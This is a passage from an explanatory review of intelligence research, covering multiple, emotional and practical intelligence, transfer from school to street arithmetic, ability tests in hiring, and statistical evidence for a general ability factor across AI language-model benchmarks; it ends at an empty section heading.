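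Gardner and Moran also compare the theory to evolution and plate tectonics, which scientists accepted because evidence accumulated from many fields, not because of one experiment. This is a fair description of how large theories succeed, but some of the evidence for those two theories came from predictions that could have turned out false. In *Multiple Intelligences, the Mozart Effect, and Emotional Intelligence*, Waterhouse (2006) found no published studies that validated Gardner's theory and argued that nobody could test it until he defined the components of each intelligence. Gardner has chosen not to develop more tests himself, partly because schools might use them to label children, for instance as "music smart".

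Supporters of Gardner's theory have turned to brain research instead. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to skills within the eight intelligences. Waterhouse replies that the researchers behind such reviews never measured the brains of people using a particular intelligence. In one review of 318 studies, the areas said to be distinctive to linguistic intelligence covered nearly the whole brain. She also argues that the brain has no separate network for language at all. Some neuroscientists disagree on this point, so test scores provide firmer evidence against Gardner's theory than brain research does.

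Musical and bodily skill have the strongest case for being separate abilities. Both showed little relation to general ability in Visser's study, some savants have musical skill far above their general ability, and a good test of either skill would presumably help predict who does well at the piano or in ballet. Whether to call them intelligences is largely a question of definition. The University of Twente's *Do teachers need to take different types of intelligence into account?* (2026) makes the conventional case that musical and athletic excellence works differently from the reasoning ability that "intelligence" has traditionally meant. According to White, Gardner would accept "intellectual competences" or "cognitive skills" instead. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial and naturalist intelligences are mental abilities by any definition, but they are not independent of one another.

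### Understanding people and emotions

In Visser's study, people who did well on tests of interpersonal intelligence also tended to do well on reasoning tests. The case for a separate ability rests more on evidence that one ability can be lost while others remain. Davis and colleagues point to disorders that destroy social judgement, and to research on how children come to understand other minds, as strong evidence for a distinct interpersonal intelligence. White is less convinced, noting that the brain-damage evidence in Gardner's original book concerned changes in mood, such as depression, and not a loss of understanding. In the same book, Gardner conceded that he had little evidence for the two personal intelligences from exceptional individuals, experiments or mental tests.

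Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed emotional intelligence as an ability in 1990. Researchers have measured it with both ability tests and self-report questionnaires. In an ability test, people solve problems, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or choosing the action most likely to calm a friend. In a self-report questionnaire, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "I am good at sensing what others feel".

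A self-report questionnaire on emotional intelligence measures what people believe about themselves, which may depend on their confidence and personality as much as on their skill. People who are bad at reading emotions may also be bad at noticing their mistakes. Visser's participants rated their own abilities, and the ratings matched their performance for some of the intelligences but not others. A low correlation between a questionnaire and an IQ test therefore doesn't show that emotional ability is separate from general ability.

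Ability tests are also hard to score because, unlike mathematics problems, questions such as how best to calm a friend usually have no provable answer. Test designers therefore often rely on the opinion of experts or of most people, so someone with unusual but accurate insight could lose marks.

MacCann and colleagues (2014) gave 688 students ability tests to find out where emotional intelligence belongs among other mental abilities. The tests covered five broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallised intelligence and visual processing, as well as perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. The scores fitted a hierarchy in which emotional intelligence was another broad ability beneath the general factor. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on the general factor, which therefore accounted for 64% of its variance (0.80 squared) and left 36% distinct.

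On this evidence, emotional intelligence is a real ability but not a separate type of intelligence. It is about as independent as the broad abilities that CHC theory already includes. The data also adequately fitted a second model, in which perceiving, understanding and managing emotions were three correlated abilities with no single emotional intelligence above them. That model is compatible with Waterhouse's 2006 argument that emotional intelligence lacked a unified, well-supported definition.

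To test whether emotional intelligence has predictive power of its own, researchers need to measure an outcome, such as how well nurses or salespeople do their jobs, rather than only model how test scores group together. They can then check whether emotional intelligence scores improve a prediction that already includes general ability and personality. The prediction has to include personality because a cheerful, patient person may handle people well without being especially good at reading them.

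### Practical intelligence and tacit knowledge

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist then at Yale, defined practical intelligence as the ability to find the best fit between oneself and one's surroundings, whether by adapting to them, changing them or choosing new ones. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) explains why it might differ from the ability to do well in exams. An exam question defines the problem, includes all the necessary information and has one right answer. In everyday life, people often have to work out what the problem is, find the missing information and choose between several solutions, each with drawbacks.

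Sternberg's group studied practical intelligence mainly through tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from experience, usually without being taught, and often cannot put into words. One of their examples, from a US Army company commander, is how to deal with a superior who micromanages, which no manual explained. The commander took him only two problems, both too serious to handle alone, and was left in peace. Another company commander, who constantly brought him routine matters, lost the post after 12 months.

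To build a test, researchers collect real incidents that taught people an important lesson about their job. They turn each incident into a short description with a list of possible responses. In one example, a manager with two feuding subordinates could meet each of them alone or bring them together to air their grievances. Test-takers either pick the best and worst responses or rate how good each one is. Their score depends on how closely their answers match a standard, which often comes from experts in the job.

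Suppose experts rate the separate meetings 8 out of 9 and the joint meeting 4. Someone who answers 7 and 5 differs from the experts by a total of two points, and someone who answers 3 and 8 differs by nine, so the first person gets the better score. As with tests of emotional intelligence, this method can't reward anyone whose judgment is better than the experts'.

Hedlund and colleagues report that tacit-knowledge scores were related to salary, to sales and to performance ratings for bank managers. Among academic psychologists, they were related to publications and citations. In two studies, people with more years in a job tended to score lower, although people at higher levels in the organisation scored better. This fits the idea that some people learn more than others from the same experience.

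The claim that tacit knowledge tests predict performance beyond IQ rests on studies that used both kinds of test. Among business executives, tacit knowledge explained a further 32% of the variance in performance on a management simulation beyond what an IQ test explained. Among military leaders, it explained only 4 to 6% of the variance in leadership effectiveness beyond verbal ability. Both results support Sternberg's claim, but they differ so much that neither is a good guide to how much the tests would add in another job.

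### The dispute with Gottfredson

In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003), Linda Gottfredson, a specialist in intelligence and employment at the University of Delaware, attacked the claim that practical intelligence is a general ability distinct from the general factor and at least as good at predicting success. She argued that Sternberg's group had reported results selectively. She also thought that a few poorly documented studies, in five occupations, could not support such a broad conclusion whatever their results. Sternberg replied in the same journal, and Gottfredson published a rejoinder.

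Much of the argument depends on how closely tacit knowledge is related to general ability. According to Hedlund and colleagues, scores on tests of the two had no significant correlation among undergraduates, business managers and salespeople, and almost none among Air Force recruits. Among military leaders the correlation ranged from near zero to 0.25, and another group of researchers also found 0.25 in undergraduates. Sternberg's side argues that the tests overlap but measure different things, since scores with a correlation of 0.25 share only about 6% of their variance.

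These correlations probably understate the relationship, because many of the participants, such as executives and officers, came from groups already selected for academic ability. If tacit knowledge and IQ correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, the expected correlation drops to about 0.28 in a group whose IQs vary only half as much. Unreliable tests would lower it further, as Spearman showed.

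Selection is less likely to explain the Air Force recruits' results, because they are a more varied group. But they took a tacit-knowledge test designed for managers, and many may not have had enough experience to do much better than guess. A study in Kenya is harder to dismiss. It found that tacit knowledge correlated negatively with scores on conventional ability tests, and a narrow range of ability would not by itself turn a positive correlation negative. Hedlund and colleagues suggest that in some communities people develop practical skills at the expense of academic ones. If so, children who spend more time on one kind of skill have less time for the other, which doesn't tell us whether the two draw on different abilities.

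The disagreement is narrower than it sometimes appears. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, a paper from Sternberg's group, Grigorenko and colleagues accept the solid evidence that conventional tests have predictive power and say they would not replace them with practical ones. Researchers still disagree about whether tacit-knowledge tests measure a second ability or simply what somebody has learned about a job.

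Even if tests of these abilities predict performance, that doesn't show that the abilities are separate. A written test on electrical wiring would probably help an employer choose between electricians with the same IQ, but that wouldn't be evidence of a separate wiring intelligence. Results from a business school also suggest that academic and practical ability overlap. Hedlund and colleagues describe a project in which more than 800 MBA students answered practical management problems. In early results from the first class, their scores improved predictions of grades on a consulting project, as the theory of practical intelligence would suggest, but also of ordinary first-year grades.

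According to Riot IQ, a company that sells an IQ test, Gottfredson's theoretical objection is that the concept of practical intelligence is contradictory, because it has to be both specific to a context and common to many. Sternberg could answer that the knowledge is specific but the ability to acquire it is general, just as a vocabulary test covers particular words but is a good indicator of general ability. However, a general ability to learn from experience sounds a lot like what the general factor is supposed to reflect.

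Sternberg's view has some support from evidence that practical skill can be unrelated to IQ. Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker found no relationship between racetrack gamblers' IQ and their skill at predicting the odds, which involved complex calculations. But the gamblers had long experience of this one activity, so the finding shows that expertise can develop without a high IQ, not that they had a general practical talent. A stronger test would be to follow people as they started unfamiliar jobs. If those with the most tacit knowledge from their old job also learned the unwritten rules of the new one fastest, even compared with colleagues of the same IQ, practical intelligence would look much more like a separate ability.

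## Does what people learn in school carry over to practical life?

Arithmetic is a good test, because the same sum can come up in a classroom and at a market stall. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) tested five children, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods on the streets of Recife, in north-eastern Brazil. The children had one to eight years of schooling. At work they did sums such as the price of four coconuts or the change from 500 cruzeiros without pencil and paper.

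The researchers first posed as customers and asked the children 63 questions while buying things. Within a week, the same interviewer gave the children a formal test based on those questions, partly as word problems and partly as plain arithmetic. The children answered 98.2% of the questions correctly at the stall, 73.7% of the word problems and only 36.8% of the plain arithmetic problems. The formal test always came second, so practice should, if anything, have raised those scores.

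The children also used different methods in the two settings. At the stall they usually solved multiplication problems by adding the price repeatedly. In the formal test they tried to follow the written routines they had been taught in school, and often confused the steps for addition with those for multiplication.

The study included only five children. It also couldn't show whether children who do well at school would cope at a stall, because it tested carry-over only in the other direction.

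### Market children and schoolchildren in India

The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and their colleagues tested whether skills carry over from school to practical life, and from practical life to school, in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. According to ZME Science, more than 1,400 working children and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling took part.

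MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* describes a typical purchase. A researcher posing as a shopper asks for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child has to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note. In the first study, 201 children working in Kolkata's markets got such problems right 95 to 98% of the time by the second try.

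A child who sells potatoes every day might remember the price of half a kilogram instead of calculating it. Deccan Herald reports that the shoppers therefore asked for quantities that ordinary customers don't buy. Hardly anyone would have memorised the price of 1.4 kilograms of onions, let alone the total with 800 grams of potatoes.

The same children then took a standard Indian mathematics test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could solve two subtraction problems with two-digit numbers. A second study, of 400 working children in Delhi, had similar results. Many of these children were still at school, but only about 15% of those in school had reached average proficiency in mathematics.

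The Delhi study also included 200 pupils who did not work in markets, from 17 schools. 96% could solve typical school problems when they had pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves. The figure fell to 60% in a pretend market with the same help. A third study, of more than 200 children in Delhi, compared the two groups directly.

| Task | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
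|---|---|---|
| Market transaction, schoolchildren with little time and no pencil or paper | 85% | 10% |
| Written division and subtraction, with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about buying two vegetables, without aids | about 33% | under 1% |

Much of the schoolchildren's difficulty was probably with quick mental arithmetic rather than with markets. In the pretend market, they got 60% right with paper and plenty of time but only 10% without them, although these results come from different studies with different questions. Lack of practice at mental arithmetic can't explain the working children's results in the same way, because they did well in a real sale, yet only a third of them solved a word problem about a similar purchase.

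Nobody assigned the children to work or school at random, so the groups may have differed in family income or teaching quality. This weakens the comparison between groups, but not the finding that the same child could do a calculation in one setting and fail at a similar one in another.

Banerjee explains the schoolchildren's results by saying that "they learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". The working children seemed to use tricks that depend on round numbers. To multiply 43 by 11, they could take 43 tens and add another 43. Banerjee may be right, but the experiments didn't measure understanding, and children can understand a written method yet be too slow to use it in their heads.

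School and street mathematics are not completely separate. Nearly half of the working children managed the written problems. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Geoffrey Saxe's research on young candy sellers, found that those who had been to school used limited parts of their school mathematics in their trade.

### Experts at the racetrack

Adults' practical skills also don't always match their test scores. A well-known example is the racetrack gamblers in Ceci and Liker's *A Day at the Races* (1986). The 14 experts had an average IQ of 100.8 and the 16 non-experts 99.3, according to Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald's *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (2019).

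Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry reanalysed the data in 1988. Among the experts, IQ correlated at 0.35 with success in naming the top horse, or 0.59 after correction for measurement error. Among the non-experts, the correlation was −0.25, or −0.42 after correction. The reanalysis casts doubt on the claim that IQ is unrelated to the skill, but it doesn't establish a relationship either, because in groups this small an uncorrected correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

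The gamblers were also an unusual sample because they had chosen to bet on horses. The University of Eastern Finland reports that among more than 15,000 Finnish men, those with higher numerical IQs were more likely to take up skill-based gambling such as horse racing. People with low IQs who keep going to the track may do so because they are unusually good at betting, which would hide some of the relationship between IQ and skill.

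In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn later reported that such knowledge did not transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone pointed out the similarities. This suggests that people may have knowledge that would help them but fail to notice that it applies.

### What training experiments show

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people at tasks such as judging the areas of paper shapes and found that the improvement carried over only partly to shapes of other kinds and sizes. They proposed that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Under this theory, transfer between similar tasks (near transfer) should be frequent and transfer between dissimilar tasks (far transfer) rare. For example, studying analytic geometry should help a student learn calculus, but studying Latin grammar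 should not.

Programmes meant to train the mind in general are a demanding test of the theory. Many exercise working memory, for example by having people remember longer and longer sequences. Working memory is closely related to fluid reasoning, so if the exercises increased people's working memory, their reasoning should improve too.

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined existing meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. For each study, they subtracted the control group's improvement from the trained group's and divided the difference by the standard deviation of scores before training. A result of 0.20 would equal three points on an IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15.

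Two problems tend to inflate such results. First, people may do better because they expect the training to work, so the researchers looked separately at studies with active control groups, which also did something engaging and mentally demanding. Second, journals are more likely to publish positive findings. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if the small published studies report suspiciously large effects, researchers can estimate how much the unpublished studies would lower the average.

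| Training and outcome | All studies, uncorrected | Active controls only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Memory training, effect on memory tasks (near) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Memory training, effect on other abilities (far) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, effect on other abilities (far) | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The last row adds video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games that involve physical exercise. Sala and colleagues chose among several corrections for publication bias, and when there was no clear evidence of an effect, they generally took the estimate closest to zero. That choice favours their conclusion, but it makes little difference here because the average far-transfer effect in studies with active controls was only 0.04 before the correction.

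Near transfer was larger in children than in adults. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that gains on a memory task were proportional to its similarity to the training task, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. Sala and colleagues suspect that trainees get better at a type of task without gaining any memory capacity. If their capacity had grown, their reasoning should have improved as well.

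They also call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, which is more than the data can support. The studies tested people immediately after fairly short programmes, and only three of the chess studies had active controls. Ronny Scherer and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of computer programming lessons also reported positive far transfer. Still, the evidence against quick, general improvements from mental exercise is strong. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019) pooled 50 studies of this commercial programme and found consistent, near-zero effects on abilities like attention and intelligence.

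### What school does to IQ scores

School lasts much longer than any training programme, and it does raise IQ scores. People with more education have higher IQs partly because children who do well on tests stay at school longer, so researchers have to separate this from the effect of schooling itself. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 meta-analysis combined studies that did this in three ways. Some compared people who had the same IQ at first but later got different amounts of education. Some looked at changes in the law that made pupils stay at school longer. Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Across more than 600,000 people, an extra year of education raised scores by about one to five IQ points, depending on the method.

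A higher IQ score doesn't necessarily mean higher general ability. Lessons might improve the ability that all the tests share, or only the particular skills that some of the tests use. In the first case, scores should rise most on the tests most closely related to the general factor. In the second, they should rise most on the tests that use the skills taught in the lessons.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared these possibilities in 2015, using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a set of tests at about 70. In the statistical model that fitted best after accounting for the scores at 11, education improved specific skills directly and had no effect on the general factor. The study did not assign participants to different amounts of schooling, so motivation or family background may account for some of the gains. But the pattern is consistent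 with the training experiments and with the uneven rise in scores across generations.

School is still useful in practical life because it teaches specific skills, such as reading, writing and working out percentages, that people need in a great many jobs. Such skills can be valuable almost everywhere without making anyone better at unrelated things.

### How well ability tests predict job performance

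Employers can learn something from a test of word puzzles and number series even though skills transfer poorly, because scores can correlate without transfer. Sala and colleagues suggest that this happens because people with high cognitive ability acquire knowledge faster in every field they take up. Someone who has learned a lot of vocabulary will probably also learn the company's accounting software quickly.

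This explanation fits best at the start of a job. Hambrick and colleagues report that scores on tests of cognitive ability correlate at around 0.50 with performance in job training. The evidence is less clear for people with long experience, at least in games and music. Across 19 studies of chess, the average correlation between cognitive ability and skill was only 0.22. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones, but nearly all the unranked players were young and nearly all the ranked players adults, so age may explain the difference. In a study of 263 players of the board game Go, fluid intelligence correlated with choosing good moves about as strongly among experts as among beginners. Hambrick and colleagues conclude that in ordinary jobs, ability tests still predict performance after extensive experience.

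Researchers disagree about how well intelligence tests predict job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, for decades the standard reference, put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 because they disagreed with a statistical correction, not because they had found that tests work less well than before.

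The correction is for range restriction, the same narrowing that probably weakened the correlations between tacit knowledge and IQ among executives and officers. Employers want to know how well a test would predict performance among everyone who applies, but researchers can only measure the performance of people who were hired, whose scores may be closer together. The standard formula is

R = Ur / √(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

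where r is the correlation among employees, R is the estimated correlation among applicants, and U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.25 with supervisors' ratings. Ratings are unreliable, because two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. If their reliability is 0.6, dividing 0.25 by the square root of 0.6 gives a corrected correlation of 0.32. If the applicants' scores were also 1.5 times as spread out as the employees', correcting for that raises the estimate to 0.46. If the spread was the same in both groups, the estimate stays at 0.32. So most of the gap between the old and new estimates can come from one assumption about the spread of scores among applicants whom the researchers never observed.

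In some studies, employers test applicants, hire the top scorers and follow them up. Far more often, researchers test people who already work for the company and were hired in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews were wrong to estimate how much hiring narrows the spread of scores from the first type of study and apply that estimate to both. They reasoned that employees who had not been chosen by the test would usually have a spread of scores close to that of the applicants, and recommended leaving studies of current employees uncorrected unless there was good evidence of narrowing.

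In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that a general rule against correcting these studies was premature. Employers who don't use an ability test may still select for ability through interviews and qualifications. This can lower the correlation between test scores and performance even when it barely narrows the spread of scores. Suppose that among applicants an ability test correlates at 0.40 with performance, and that interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with the test and 0.4 with performance. If the employer hires the half of the applicants with the highest interview ratings, the employees' test scores will be only about 8% less spread out than the applicants', but the correlation between the test and performance will fall to 0.31.

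So 0.31 may well be too low for jobs with strict selection. But there is no good reason to go back to 0.51 as a general figure, because that would mean assuming strong narrowing in studies that mostly had no direct evidence of it. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues reviewed studies from this century and estimated an even lower correlation of 0.22.

If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about 67 of every 100 people with above-average scores will also perform above average, and the other 33 will perform below average. At a correlation of 0.3, the split is about 60 to 40, compared with 50 to 50 if the employer ignored the test. Ceci (2000), in *So Near and Yet So Far*, accepts that such tests can be very useful for choosing a few people from many applicants, but maintains that researchers still don't know quite what the scores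 mean.

### A fair human standard for AI systems

Critics who call a language model book-smart often compare it to a person who can apply what they learned at school to whatever comes up. Judging by the schoolchildren in Delhi, such people are rare. Many people do well in exams and fail at related practical tasks, so the same failure alone doesn't show that a model lacks intelligence.

A fairer comparison is with people who have the usual training for the task, working with the same tools and under the same time limit. These conditions matter a great deal, since the Delhi pupils would look competent or hopeless at market arithmetic depending on whether they had paper. A model meant to run a market stall should be compared with the children who already run one, and their 85% is a much higher standard than the schoolchildren's 10%. Sellers of a model meant to replace trained workers can hardly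 excuse its mistakes by pointing out that untrained people make them too.

Scores on the first day don't show how well someone can learn. A pupil who started work at a stall would presumably get much better within a few weeks, although the Indian experiments didn't test this. Testing whether a model can adapt as people do therefore requires giving both the model and people time to practise and measuring how much each improves.

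An employer can also learn less from a model's exam result than from a person's. The correlation of 0.3, or 0.5, comes only from studies of human workers, and a model may have reached the same mark with far more exam practice and much less experience of the work. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation again for models.

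## Do AI systems have a general ability factor?

Researchers look for a general factor in AI systems by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then apply the methods psychologists use on human scores. If models that do well at programming also tend to do well at law and medicine, one number per model can summarize much of the table.

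How much that number captures depends on the correlations. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Four tests that correlate at 0.8, for example, give 85%.

A general factor describes only how scores on different tests vary together, not how high they are. This makes it different from artificial general intelligence, which usually means roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. A group of models that were all worse than a small child at everything would still show a strong general factor if the models that were better at reading were also better at arithmetic.

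### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models from GPT-3's generation on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means skill at predicting the next word of ordinary text. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

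A sample of 29 is small for factor analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method sorted the tasks into similar groups. The language modelling factor probably depends a lot on how developers trained the models. Instruction-trained models tended to be worse at predicting ordinary text (a correlation of −0.50) and better at reasoning (0.44).

The three-factor result conflicts less with later findings than it seems to. Later studies mostly used question-answering and problem-solving benchmarks, without tests of next-word prediction, so they had little chance of finding a language modelling factor. The other two factors, comprehension and reasoning, correlated at 0.51, about as strongly as human mental tests usually do.

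Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, while human studies typically find 40 to 50%.

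Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many of the benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so the scores contain little measurement error. Ilić and Gignac give a median reliability of 0.97 for the model tests and suggest 0.75 to 0.80 for a widely used human battery. Spearman's correction for measurement error divides a correlation by the reliability of the tests. It raises the human correlation from 0.47 to 0.60, using a reliability of 0.78, and the models' correlation from 0.73 to 0.75, using 0.97. This reduces the gap from 0.26 to 0.15.

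The 12 tests were also less varied than they sound. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, and the tests on European and American history at 0.97. Such overlap strengthens the general factor, as it would if people took three nearly identical vocabulary tests. None of the tests measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four broad abilities under a general factor, as in CHC theory, but that model produced impossible results. The only factor they found besides the general one combined knowledge with reading.

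Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, although Krakauer cites their work as concluding that it reflects achievement. Achievement here means knowledge and skill that a model acquired in training. Gignac had argued in earlier work that it describes language models better than intelligence does. But finding a general factor doesn't show which of the two it reflects, because either could produce one. The battery also had no good test of fluid reasoning, which might have helped to separate them.

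### Newer models and more varied tests

The pattern also appears in newer and harder benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including some in which the model works as an agent. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' correlations with this factor ranged from 0.77 for the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

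The same researchers tested ten models on adapted versions of three psychological tests. Overall results correlated at 0.86 with the models' average benchmark scores, but results on a picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with them (0.09). This might point to a separate visual ability, but ten models are too few to tell, since the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The models also sometimes described features that the pictures didn't contain, so some of their errors came from misreading the puzzles.

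*AGC-Bench* (2026) looks for a general factor in creativity. Across 83 models and six creative domains, a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on letter-string analogies, their measure of fluid reasoning. They conclude that creative ability in models is more than fluid reasoning. However, letter-string analogies are a narrow measure of general capability, so the creativity factor could still largely be the same factor found in other benchmarks.

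The research group Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which considers only the order in which models finish. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Another paragraph on Epoch's page swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) Models' abilities therefore cluster only slightly by subject. A model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

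Because scores on different benchmarks correlate so strongly, Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the index. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance, and the benchmarks weighted most heavily in it all count positively. That is much less of the variance than in the other studies, perhaps because these benchmarks are more varied. They include navigating a computer desktop, understanding videos and playing the factory-building game Factorio. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores based on similar models.

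A second, much weaker component separates models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest scores, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

The second component is only borderline significant. If it is real, it probably reflects what companies choose to work on, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code. A Claude model that was excellent at coding did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. According to the analysis, this is slight evidence that developers have to improve many abilities separately, but benchmark scores would look much the same if one underlying ability drove them all.

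### How much do release dates explain?

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. This alone can create a general factor, just as a study of children aged 5 to 15 would find that vocabulary correlates with long-jump distance. Psychologists avoid the problem by comparing people of the same age, but many studies of AI models pool models released over several years.

A first component can account for most of the variance in AI models' test scores even if the skills tested are related only through the models' release dates. Suppose that release date accounts for 60% of the variance in translation scores and 60% of the variance in geometry scores, with newer models scoring higher on both, and that the two skills are otherwise unrelated. Each score then has a correlation of √0.6 with release date, so the two scores have a correlation of √0.6 × √0.6, or 0.6, with each other.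 With five such skills, the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68%, of the variance, which is more than it usually accounts for in human tests.

The 60% in this example is realistic. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, and 19 of them had results on all of five well-known benchmarks:

- MMLU, exam questions in many subjects
- GSM8K, school word problems
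- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond

Release date accounted for between 47% of the variance (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond).

The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in the five benchmarks. To remove the time trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. A model that was good for its time on one benchmark tended to be good for its time on the others. All ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

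Release dates therefore account for some of the general factor, but not all of it. A straight line may not remove the whole trend, because the pace of progress has varied. But Krakauer also found a strong first component among models released within a few months of one another. Time is also unlikely to explain most of Ilić and Gignac's factor, because the middle half of their models joined the leaderboard within 99 days of one another.

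### Has the factor become weaker?

Krakauer's paper is called *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* because the first component was largest in 2023 and early 2024 and smaller afterwards. The comparison over time uses four benchmarks and leaves out GPQA Diamond.

| Models released | Number of models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
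| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all improved their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text, so all the models' abilities improved together. Later the companies began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved more on hard mathematics and science than on recalling facts.

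The figure for the last period is based on only four models, too few to support this story. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to destroy any real relationship between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one in twenty shuffled tables. With four models, this would happen more often. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

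The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has somewhat better support, but it came before the reasoning models and may have another cause. Between the two periods, the models' average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks, much as correlations fall when an employer hires only top scorers. If the spread of scores on one benchmark halved, its correlation with another would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. The average correlation in Krakauer's data fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Specialisation may have contributed, but benchmarks becoming too easy could have had the same effect.

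#### Reasoning and execution

Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities by removing the first component from the scores and checking which benchmarks still correlated positively. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which require difficult reasoning, correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which Krakauer describes as tests of execution, correlated at 0.53. Benchmarks from different pairs correlated negatively, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. MMLU belonged to neither pair.

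Removing the first component itself produces negative correlations here, so they are not evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that models gain one ability at the expense of another. If we subtract a student's average mark from each of their five marks, the differences must add up to zero, so a student who is above their average in some subjects must be below it in others. Across many students, the average correlation between two subjects' differences is −0.25 if the differences are equally spread out in all five subjects. Removing a first component that weights five benchmarks almost equally does nearly the same thing, and the average correlation in Krakauer's data was −0.24.

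The pairing could still be informative, because the procedure doesn't determine which benchmarks end up together, but it changed over time. After Krakauer removed each period's first component, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024, but at only 0.13 among models from the following six months. GSM8K and HumanEval are also easier than the other two tests, and strong models were close to full marks on them while still improving on MATH and GPQA Diamond. That could split easy benchmarks from hard ones even if models had no separate abilities for reasoning and execution.

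Krakauer's check for a second component doesn't help to decide, because the general factor is so strong that the check could miss specialised abilities. The second component never passed the check, which compares it with components from shuffled data, but it could not have passed. Five benchmarks have five units of variance in total, and the first component, the general factor, accounted for 4.5 of them. The remaining 0.5 could not reach the threshold of 1.48 for a second component, even if it had all belonged to one specialised ability.

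### Shared data, related models and model size

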